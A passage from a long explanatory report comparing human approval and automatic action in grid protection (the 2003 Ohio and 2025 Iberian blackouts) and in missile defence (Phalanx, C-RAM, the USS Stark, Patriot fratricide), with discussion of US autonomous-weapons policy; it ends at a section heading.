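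FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme in Ohio that would cut demand in these conditions, so no automatic action was held up for approval. The operators lost the hour detecting and identifying the problem. A quicker approval procedure would have saved no time while they still believed the grid was healthy.

### Relays that took overload for a fault

The Sammis-Star line was not touching anything when its distance relay disconnected it. A distance relay locates faults by dividing voltage by current. Many of these relays have a third zone, *zone 3*, that reaches well past the far end of the line to provide backup if the protection there fails. Zone 3 usually waits one or two seconds before tripping, and it is not supposed to respond to load.

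By 16:05 the voltage at Star had fallen to 90.8 per cent of normal, and the current was 120 per cent of the line's rating. From those figures, a relay would calculate an impedance of 0.908 / 1.2, or about 76 per cent of its value at full rated load and normal voltage. The actual measurement was low enough to fall inside zone 3, so the relay tripped the line as if there were a distant short circuit. The relay operated as its settings required, but it misidentified heavy load and low voltage as a fault, much as Patriot batteries had misidentified the friendly aircraft they shot down earlier that year.

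Over the next five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped in the same way. Some had zone 2 relays that their owners had set to reach as far as zone 3 and to trip without delay. Each trip pushed more power onto the remaining lines. In Michigan, three large lines disconnected within one second. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

These trips were false actions, because the lines had no faults. But the overloads were real, and the Task Force estimated that each line might have lasted as long as 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something. One smaller line had carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal load for 20 minutes. If the decline had been slower, lasting 15 minutes to an hour, operators might have understood the situation and cut demand.

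The Task Force concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. Recordings of the trips support this well. It is much less certain that people would have used the extra time if the blackout had spread more slowly, given what they had done with the previous hour. By 16:06, however, they knew that something was wrong.

Other automatic equipment limited the damage that afternoon. As the north-east broke up into separate islands, automatic load shedding helped some of them match demand to generation, and most of New England kept its power. The investigators' simulations suggested that load shedding triggered by low voltage, which FirstEnergy did not have, might have acted by 16:09 and reduced the overloads that spread the blackout. That is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that no human or automatic action could have limited the cascade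 after 16:05:57.

### New rules for relays and load shedding

Compliance with reliability rules had been largely voluntary. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make it mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations. The US Congress provided for enforceable standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

The standard on relay loadability that FERC approved in 2010 deals directly with the zone 3 problem. *Loadability* is how much load a line can carry before its relay mistakes the load for a fault. Under the standard's main criterion, a relay must not trip when the line carries 150 per cent of its highest seasonal rating and the voltage is at 85 per cent of normal. In the terms used above, the impedance would then be 0.85 / 1.5, or 57 per cent of its value at full rated load. Sammis-Star tripped at roughly 76 per cent, so a relay that met the criterion would probably have left it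 in service. (The comparison is rough, because it leaves out the angle between voltage and current, which also affects the relay.)

The new settings let a relay tolerate more load but shorten its reach along neighbouring lines, so it may be unable to back up their protection. Owners may then need other backup, such as a second relay system or equipment that detects a stuck line breaker.

NERC's standards also came to require grid operators to have plans for cutting demand by hand and to be able to carry them out quickly enough for the emergency. In 2012 FERC approved a standard for automatic load shedding at low frequency. This kind of load shedding would not have helped in the crucial hour of 2003, because the grid as a whole had enough power. The danger came from overloaded lines and low voltage around Cleveland, so the Task Force also wanted companies to consider load shedding triggered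 by voltage.

### High voltage in Spain

The Iberian blackout had nearly the opposite cause. It was the first in Europe to result from *overvoltage*, which is voltage above the range equipment is designed to withstand. High voltage can break down insulation, so generators and transformers have protection that disconnects them when the voltage rises too far.

Voltage on a large grid depends mainly on *reactive power*. Lines and machines on an alternating-current grid store energy in electric and magnetic fields and return it a moment later. Reactive power, measured in megavars, is the size of this back-and-forth flow. It delivers no energy overall, but voltage rises wherever equipment supplies more of it than other equipment absorbs. Lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power.

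A *shunt reactor* is a large coil, connected between a line and earth, that lowers the voltage by absorbing reactive power. It can only be on or off, whereas a generator with suitable controls can adjust its absorption continuously. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish transmission grid, said its reactors worked correctly but could not make up for the dynamic control that some generators were required to provide.

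Many Spanish wind and solar plants had no such dynamic control. The rules had them run at a fixed *power factor*, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars for each megawatt it generates. If these plants reduce their output by 500 megawatts, the grid loses about 100 megavars of absorption and the voltage rises, even if it was already too high.

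In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed these oscillations by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. Both measures reduced the load on lines and raised the voltage. By 12:32, the oscillations had died down and voltages on the main 400,000-volt network were below 420,000 volts, within limits. The table shows what happened next, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

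| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points, while large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnect in several provinces |
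| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Relays disconnect the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Small plants and rooftop panels were also dropping out. Each loss further reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused the next loss. The relays that cut the lines to France acted correctly, and the rest of Europe kept its power, except for a small area near the border.

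### Reactors that people could not switch in time

At 12:32, Spain had about 58 per cent of its reactor capacity connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, which ENTSO-E found was too slow.

The timing makes that easy to believe. The first large disconnection, near Granada, came 57 seconds after the voltage began to rise, and the next came 19 seconds later. In those 57 seconds, operators would have had to distinguish a dangerous rise from the fluctuations they had been seeing all morning, then choose reactors and connect them. After the Granada loss, they had about half of the 35 seconds that the NTSB allowed the crew of Flight 1549.

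Part of the reason so much capacity was disconnected is that operators had just switched it off. They had removed reactors to raise the voltage, which was low during the oscillations. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, including the disconnection of 17 reactors within ten minutes. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. When the voltage later rose, the reactors they had disconnected were not available to lower it.

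The operators also had poor information about the effect of their own actions. EPRI points out that software that checks whether a grid could survive the next failure typically runs every five to 15 minutes, so its results are out of date after a burst of switching. According to pv magazine, the Spanish operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. They seem never to have been given a tool to show this, whereas the Ohio operators had lost a tool they normally had.

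Machines can do this kind of switching. France's grid operator uses automatic controllers on about half of its reactors and capacitors (devices that supply reactive power). EPRI also describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, when automatic equipment switched 35 devices in quick succession and helped to prevent a collapse. The expert panel that investigated the Iberian blackout recommended automatic control of reactors, Power Magazine reports, but the panel cannot enforce its recommendations.

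The recommendation is sensible, but there is only indirect evidence that automatic switching would have saved the Iberian grid. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They did not show whether local controllers could have connected the existing reactors quickly enough and in the right places. The Swedish case involved a single fault, whereas in Spain dozens of plants were disconnecting one after another. Automatic controllers might also have disconnected reactors during the oscillations, as the operators did, but they could have reconnected them sooner. EPRI warns that a badly designed scheme can switch too often or create abnormal voltages itself.

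The sources on this question also have interests in it. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review. Energy Institute reports that Aelec, the trade association of Spanish electrical utilities, blamed Red Eléctrica for failing to arrange enough voltage control, while Red Eléctrica mainly blamed generators that did not follow the rules. ENTSO-E is an association of grid operators, but the panel it set up included regulators and had leaders from two countries that the blackout did not affect. The panel found fault on both sides and declined to assign liability.

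### Generators that disconnected too easily

Besides the reactors being connected too late, many generators disconnected too early. Power Magazine reports that overvoltage protection at some plants was set below the limits in the rules, so those plants disconnected when they should have stayed on. Others tripped instantly, although a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. These false actions fed the cascade directly because each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power.

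*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage of the panel's report in which Spanish voltage exceeds 110 per cent of its nominal value for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts a high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

Even correct relay settings would have left little margin. Spain allowed its 400,000-volt network to reach 435,000 volts at times, whereas most of Europe sets the limit at 420,000. Its rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on their age. A plant could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the grid was permitted to reach. The conflict was between two limits that people had written, so changing the plant's relay settings could not fix it.

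Owners have good reason to prefer sensitive protection, because an unnecessary trip usually costs a plant a few hours of sales, while a missed overvoltage can destroy a transformer. But when many owners make the same choice, most of the risk falls on the grid, as it did with the data centres in July 2024.

The contribution of the wrong settings is hard to measure. Investigators could not establish why some of the smaller plants reduced output or disconnected, and grid operators could not monitor most rooftop systems. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop panels tripped as the transmission voltage rose, but the data cover only part of the total.

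### Load shedding that worked and did not help

Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but did not prevent the 2025 blackout. As the loss of generation lowered the grid's frequency, relays disconnected pumps and then groups of customers.

High voltage had left the Iberian grid short of power by then. Cutting demand, known as load shedding, leaves lines more lightly loaded, so they supply more reactive power and the voltage rises further. EPRI says that on grids with weak voltage control, load shedding tends to make an overvoltage worse and hasten the collapse. Some of the disconnected districts also had solar panels, so the grid lost generation along with demand.

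More inertia from spinning mass would not have solved the problem either, because the main trouble was failing voltage control, which inertia does not correct. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes the panel's finding that the Iberian grid would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much higher inertia.

The load shedding needed no human approval during the blackout and did not malfunction, but engineers had approved it in advance for a different kind of emergency. The panel recommended updating load-shedding schemes so that they also respond to rapid changes in voltage.

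### Decisions that had hours to spare

The final minute was too short for people to act, but some of the decisions that led to it were not urgent. Red Eléctrica had planned the day's generation the day before. One generator became unavailable that night, and nobody replaced it. According to EPRI, the number of generators scheduled to control voltage on 28 April was the lowest of 2025.

Voltages rose into the emergency range several times that morning, and at about 10:30 high voltage caused some demand to disconnect. EPRI suggests that operators could have started fast hydroelectric generators, which can control voltage continuously. Phone recordings show that the operators knew the south was short of such generation. They referred to the *merit order*, the ranking by price that decides which plants run, as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether they believed they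 could override it.

Automatic reactors would not remove the delay caused by an operator's doubts about the rules. An operator who has two hours to start another power station, but is unsure the rules allow it, may end up with one minute to switch reactors. This delay also makes the cause of the blackout harder to isolate. Connecting 58 per cent of the reactors might have been enough if more generators had been controlling voltage, and the sensitive settings might never have mattered if all the reactors had been connected.

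Blame is equally hard to divide in Ohio, where better tree trimming, working alarms or an early cut in demand might each have stopped the cascade. Investigators can simulate one change at a time, but the results do not add up to shares of blame. Both blackouts show that a cascade, once it has begun, can move too fast for people to stop, and that protection systems can spread it while following their settings exactly. They cannot show how often either happens, because investigators study the cases in which the defences failed.

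### How often protection goes wrong

Routine statistics give a better idea of how common relay errors are. In the western United States, 53 of 1,223 protection-system operations in the last quarter of 2025 were misoperations, or 4.3 per cent. One quarter is a small sample, so the underlying rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 5.5 per cent, assuming misoperations occur independently. The rate for the middle of the continent in 2024 was a little higher, at nearly 6 per cent, but this does not show that protection is improving, because regions differ in their equipment and weather.

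A rate of 4.3 per cent means that when a protection system operated, or should have, it behaved wrongly about once in 23 times. The rate excludes the continuous checks in which relays nearly always do nothing, correctly, so the share of all relay decisions that are wrong is lower. Most misoperations are unnecessary trips, and most do little harm. They become dangerous when the grid is already under stress and many relays share the same weakness, as the zone 3 relays did in 2003.

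Both blackouts fit the usual pattern, in which wrong settings cause more unnecessary trips than broken relays do. The relays on Sammis-Star and at many of the Spanish plants had no defect. They acted on settings that people had chosen, with plenty of time, for conditions other than the ones that arose. Reviewers can find such errors after an ordinary trip, before they contribute to a blackout, so the Iberian panel recommended that grid operators check every unexpected generator disconnection. The statistics cover only protection systems and don't measure how often operators act too late.

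## How do rocket and missile defences divide decisions between crew and machine?

Missile defence crews have more time to act than a power-line fault allows, but often only seconds. Whether a person has time to approve the shot depends on how far away the threat is, how fast it flies and how long the interceptor takes to reach it.

Phalanx, a US Navy gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles, may have only seconds to stop one. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, one version in automatic control ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600 metres. A missile covers those last 3,600 metres in 12 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, or in 4 seconds at 900 metres a second.

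The useful time is even shorter. NavWeaps gives the gun's maximum effective range as 1,490 metres, and the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) rates its effectiveness as low within 500 metres. The slower missile covers the 990 metres between those ranges in 3.3 seconds, and the faster one in 1.1 seconds.

Mortar rounds, rockets and ballistic missiles fly in arcs, so basic physics gives a rough figure for them. Without air resistance, a projectile launched at 45 degrees stays in the air for:

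flight time = √(2 × range / g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The projectile arrives at a speed of √(range × g). The table uses these formulas for three typical ranges. It also includes two anti-ship missiles, timed from 9,100 metres away, the distance at which Phalanx starts ranking threats.

| Threat | Time to impact | Speed on arrival (metres a second) | Time to cross the last 2 km |
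|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar round fired from 4 km away | 29 seconds | 200 | 10 seconds |
| Rocket fired from 10 km away | 45 seconds | 310 | 6 seconds |
| Ballistic missile fired from 300 km away | 4 minutes | 1,700 | 1 second |
| Slower anti-ship missile | 30 seconds | 300 | 7 seconds |
| Faster anti-ship missile | 10 seconds | 900 | 2 seconds |

The interceptor's own flight takes up part of this time. The land version of Phalanx, which the US Army calls C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), fires shells at incoming rounds. The shells are effective against mortar rounds up to 2,000 metres away and take 3.69 seconds to travel that far. To hit the mortar round in the table at that distance, the gun has to fire about 14 seconds before the round would land. That leaves about 15 seconds after the launch to detect the round, track it and approve the shot. The crew can fire later, but with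 fewer chances to hit.

Missiles reach further than guns, but crews must fire them earlier. Sea Sparrow, a ship-launched missile, takes 25 seconds to fly 6.5 kilometres, according to the National Research Council. An anti-ship missile at 300 metres a second travels 7.5 kilometres in that time, so to intercept it 6.5 kilometres from the ship, the crew must launch when it is 14 kilometres away.

### How Phalanx engages a missile

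*Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that the Navy wanted Phalanx to respond faster than people can. The manufacturer's presentation, *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), divides an engagement into six steps: search, assign, track, recommend fire, fire and assess the kill. One mounting carries the radars, the computer and the gun.

The crew make their most important decision when they choose the gun's mode, before the search begins. The gun can run with a person in the loop, run autonomously, or sit in stand-by. Once the gun is active, the search radar scans for moving objects and the computer decides which of them are threats.

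The decision to fire depends largely on how an object moves. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* describes Phalanx as detecting and shooting at rapidly approaching objects without human permission. A friendly aircraft flying low and fast towards the ship can look like a threat. The aircraft's safety depends mainly on the crew, who can warn it away by radio or keep the gun out of automatic mode while friendly aircraft are near.

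The computer then assigns a target to the tracking radar, and the gun turns to follow it. Later versions turn at about 115 degrees a second, so half a turn takes less than two seconds. They also have an infrared camera that lets a crew member look at the target. If a friendly aircraft has met the computer's criteria for a target, looking through the camera may be the crew's last chance to recognise it.

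Next, the system recommends fire. The gun then waits for the crew's approval or, in automatic mode, fires by itself.

During the burst, the radar tracks both the target and the gun's own bullets, measures how far the bullets miss, and corrects the aim. When the computer classifies the target as destroyed, it stops firing and can turn to the next one. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 in the second or so that an alert operator might need to notice a mistake and react. It empties a 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds, and reloading can take several minutes, so firing by mistake can endanger the ship as well as the aircraft.

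### What changes on land

The Army first sent C-RAM to Iraq in 2005 to protect its bases. Friendly aircraft flew nearby and people lived under the gun's line of fire, so the land version needed more safeguards than the version used on ships.

Separate radars detect a round in flight and work out where it came from. The system then warns people to take cover, with strobe lights and other signals. A false warning does little harm, so it need not wait for approval. In March 2009, 15 bases had the warning equipment, and only three of them also had guns, according to Bloodsworth (2009) in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives*.

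While the round is in flight, the computer predicts where it will land. Martin's presentation describes the gun as engaging targets that can reach the defended area, so the gun need not fire at a round heading for an empty field. In August 2021, attackers fired five rockets at Kabul airport. Defense Daily reported that C-RAM destroyed one, three landed outside the airfield and the last landed inside without doing harm. That pattern fits a system that fires only at rockets that threaten the defended area, but it does not prove that the gun held its fire for that reason.

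Several safeguards protect friendly aircraft. Supervisors can program sectors in which the gun will not fire, and change them as aircraft come and go. The Army's command network sends the gun information about the air traffic around the base. A site can also have a radar with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, although Martin lists this as optional equipment. The gun's operators also check the target.

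The Navy fires solid rounds over water, but over land these could kill someone when they fall, so C-RAM uses explosive shells that destroy themselves if they miss.

### Whether C-RAM crews approve each engagement

Accounts of who authorises C-RAM to fire seem to conflict. According to NavWeaps, the C-RAM system itself authorises the gun to open fire when it detects a round. *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009), an Army report on a course for gun operators, says that soldiers in an operations cell give approval and sailors at the gun take a last look to make sure the target is not a friendly aircraft.

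Bloodsworth's diagram of the network helps to reconcile them. It shows a "fire permit" message travelling from the command network to the gun. Someone looking only at the equipment would see one computer authorise another, even if a soldier in the cell had released the message.

Brabenec's report is the better guide to practice because it draws on instructors who had served with the gun in Iraq. It is good evidence that, around 2009, people approved C-RAM's shots before it fired. The timing also makes this plausible, since 15 seconds is enough for a trained crew to approve a shot at a single mortar round.

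It is less clear how much each approval covered. A permit might apply to one round, to a whole salvo or to everything that enters a sector for the next minute. In the last case, the crew would be approving fire under general conditions more than any particular shot. Martin lists both in-the-loop and autonomous operation for the land gun, so commanders choose the procedure and could have changed it since. The gun is still in service, and U.S. Central Command shows an Army brigade firing it in an exercise in Texas in August 2025.

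In *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the Pentagon's test office judged the system very effective at reducing casualties. But that judgement covers the warnings as well as the gun, so it cannot show whether the approval step prevented any interceptions.

### Iron Dome and Aegis

Israel's Iron Dome fires missiles at short-range rockets. Its radar tracks each rocket, and a computer predicts where it will land and picks out those heading for towns or other protected places. This saves interceptors, which cost far more than the rockets. In most public descriptions, an operator authorises the launch, but by then the computer has ruled out most of the rockets that don't threaten protected places. If it wrongly rules out a dangerous rocket, the system could fail to intercept it without any operator having had a chance to correct the error.

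Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy cruisers and destroyers, gives commanders more say over the criteria. They can enter rules, known as doctrine statements, that set how the system treats an object based on characteristics such as speed, height, heading and IFF reply. A rule might raise an alert, prepare a shot for the crew to approve, or let the ship fire unless someone stops it. Commanders can switch these rules on when an attack seems likely and off when friendly aircraft are nearby.

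Like relay settings, the rules let people approve an action before the danger arises. A commander at sea can change them within minutes, whereas engineers may leave a relay's settings unchanged for years. But the commander has much less time to test them, and an enemy, unlike lightning, can study them and try to defeat them.

Good rules do not guarantee correct identification either. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a fighter, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

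### USS Stark: a gun in stand-by

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship had a Phalanx gun, but the crew never fired it or any other weapon.

The formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out, reconstructed the last 20 minutes. The tactical action officer in the table runs the ship's defence when the captain is elsewhere.

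| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The technician who operates Phalanx leaves for the toilet |
| 20:57 | The captain leaves the bridge for his cabin |
| 21:01 | A radar operator picks up the fighter |
| 21:03 | The operator asks to send a radio warning, and the tactical action officer says to wait |
| 21:05 | The fighter, 60 km away, turns towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room notices |
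| 21:07 | The fighter launches its first missile, and the tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | The fighter launches its second missile, while the crew radio two warnings and arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The crew had about two minutes to respond after the first launch and eight after the first radar contact. Two minutes would have been enough for a crew with weapons ready and people at the consoles to detect a missile and approve fire. But the technician was still away, and nobody was at the weapons control console until an officer sat down there at about 21:07. A lookout reported an incoming missile at 21:09, but the report did not reach the tactical action officer.

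The investigators found that the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack. Approval latency begins when a machine is ready to act, so it had almost nothing to do with what happened. The captain also had the authority to act, since his rules of engagement gave him the right and the duty to defend the ship and stated that US forces did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

As in Ohio in 2003, most of the time passed without anyone recognising the danger. The officers assumed the fighter would fly past, even though intelligence messages had warned of indiscriminate attacks and the captain had attended a briefing on the subject the day before.

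The gun's condition was also doubtful. It had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, and the captain had not formally reported the fault because he had been told the gun would still work in a backup mode. The crew had not fired it for practice or calibration for eight weeks, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in an approved gunnery area.

Captain Glenn Brindel gave a different explanation at a press conference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The newspaper's *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* reported his claim that he could not switch modes in time. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that, with friendly aircraft in the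 region, he would have been derelict to use automatic mode.

That argument is a reasonable case against automatic mode, but it does not justify leaving the gun on stand-by. A crew that keeps a person in the loop must have someone at the console and the gun ready to fire. On the Stark, the gun could not fire on its own and nobody was in place to operate it.

Automatic mode might have saved the ship, because it would not have depended on anyone noticing the missiles. But the missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the ship did not move into a position from which Phalanx could fire. The gun had hit Exocets in exercises, but according to Bloodsworth no Phalanx intercepted anything in combat until 2006.

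Hitting the missiles late might not have protected the Stark either. The first missile to strike the ship failed to explode, yet it did more damage than the second because it carried its burning propellant deeper inside. Defensive weapons therefore have to fire well before impact to be useful.

The Navy reprimanded Brindel and his tactical action officer, who had both faced charges of dereliction over the ship's readiness. The case is strong evidence that a plan for human approval fails if the people and equipment are not ready, but weak evidence that approval itself takes too long, because nobody on the Stark tried it.

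### The US rule on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Phalanx in automatic mode meets that definition. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

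Even officials get this wrong. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise the engagement. A former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and argues against using the term "loop" at all, because it suggests continuous supervision, which even many conventional weapons do not have.

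The directive's main control is a review by senior officials. Three must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces can field them. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including those that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for slower decisions, and a saturation attack brings more threats at once than the defenders can handle one by one.

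To qualify for this exemption, a weapon must have an operator who supervises it, and it must defend an installation, vehicle or vessel with people in it. It may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones. This limit would not stop a computer from selecting a friendly aircraft that it had mistaken for a missile, since an aircraft is also equipment.

Exempt weapons do not need the senior review, but they still need realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators and clear controls for switching them off. Officials must also document why the exemption applies.

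The U.S. Department of Defense has widened the exemption since 2012, when it covered the local defence of manned installations and platforms. The 2023 version added networked defence, in which the weapon may be away from the place it protects. Breaking Defense reported that it also exempted weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. The original argument for speed was that people would die while the crew waited for approval. That argument is weaker when only a drone is at risk.

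Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It noted that the directive itself lists many possible causes of failure, including human error, software faults, jamming and decoys.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the update will weaken safety protocols and human input.

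Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write the review process into statute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, similar to the records grid engineers keep of misoperations. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

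The definition of an autonomous weapon also matters to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits, a decision that Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) criticises. Liang describes the Pentagon's later measures against the company as coercive and unprecedented.

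Depending on how the term is defined, a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" could cover a defensive gun the Navy has used since 1980 or only weapons that nobody supervises. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

### The argument over faster drone defence

In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who led the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued that future defences should be able to identify drones and missiles, choose a weapon and destroy them without involving a person. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. According to Defense One, his reason was that swarms will soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences.

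Many drones are slow enough for a crew to assess one on its own, so the argument for automation is much stronger for swarms than for single drones. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 72 seconds to cover the 3,600 metres that a fast anti-ship missile crosses in four. A crew facing one such drone could look at it, check with another unit and still have time to fire. If 20 arrive together, the crew has an average of 3.6 seconds for each, less than a second more than the average driver needs to take over an automated car.

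Slow targets are also easier to confuse with harmless aircraft. Few friendly objects fly at a ship as fast as a missile, but helicopters, light aircraft and friendly drones can fly at the speed of a hostile drone. Martin's presentation lists slow civilian aircraft among the threats that a base's defences should be able to defeat. Radar can track such an aircraft, but nobody can tell from its speed what the pilot intends.

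The risk from a mistaken shot also depends on where the weapon is. Defense One notes that a Navy ship in open water is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by shooting at a boat racing towards it. Near a city or an airport, there are many more things a gun could hit by mistake. An enemy could also send cheap decoys to make an automatic system use up its ammunition.

Gainey's proposal takes some account of this. He would remove the person only if identification were accurate, and he said that bringing more sensors, intelligence and people to the task mattered more than relying on autonomous weapons alone. The disagreement is partly over whether identification will become good enough, and a commander's confidence is not evidence that it will.

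Jamming may be a safer place to start. The Marine Corps' MADIS, a vehicle-mounted air-defence system, can jam drones as well as shoot at them. If it jams a friendly drone by mistake, the Marines may lose the drone, but this is much less likely to kill anyone than firing a missile at a helicopter. The directive already exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

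Pentagon statements in 2026 about speeding up drone defence mostly concern delays in getting weapons into service. In October a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The guidance that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reissued in November speeds up approval to buy and field weapons, not approval to fire them (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

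Buying weapons faster does not give a crew more time to identify a target. It could make mistakes more likely if it shortens testing, when engineers have the best chance of discovering that a system confuses helicopters with drones. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would also cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds.

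## How did Patriot batteries come to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

In Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot crews made the opposite mistake from the crew of the Stark, who never fired at the missiles that hit their ship. In less than two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between those two incidents, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The military term for mistakenly killing one's own side or its allies is *fratricide*.

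Although Patriot had an automatic mode, a person took the last step before launch in both shootdowns, according to the best accounts. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves, and the officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18 may not have meant to fire.

### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where two operators sit side by side. One decides whether to engage a target, while the other helps to identify it and fires the missile, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation from an MIT course. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, which compares their *tracks* (the computer's records of moving objects) and can order the batteries to fire.

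Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, regards its semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, as a modest step beyond the older Hawk missile system. Automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the crew stops it, was a much bigger change. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, which the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, its computer ran most of the battle.

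That made sense for Safeguard, which would have intercepted the first warheads of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. A single missed warhead could have destroyed a city. Patriot works lower down, where fighters, helicopters and several kinds of missile may be in the air at once. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle ambiguous situations. The system also gave the crew few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

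When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because there was too little time for a person to take part in every step of an interception. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. One reason may be that the crews were under "weapons hold", the strictest firing rule, which allows shots only in self-defence or on a specific order, according to UPI (2003).

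The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War with great confidence in Patriot's automatic mode. The evidence for that confidence was weak, since congressional auditors later estimated that about 9 per cent of Scuds had been intercepted.

### Warnings before the invasion

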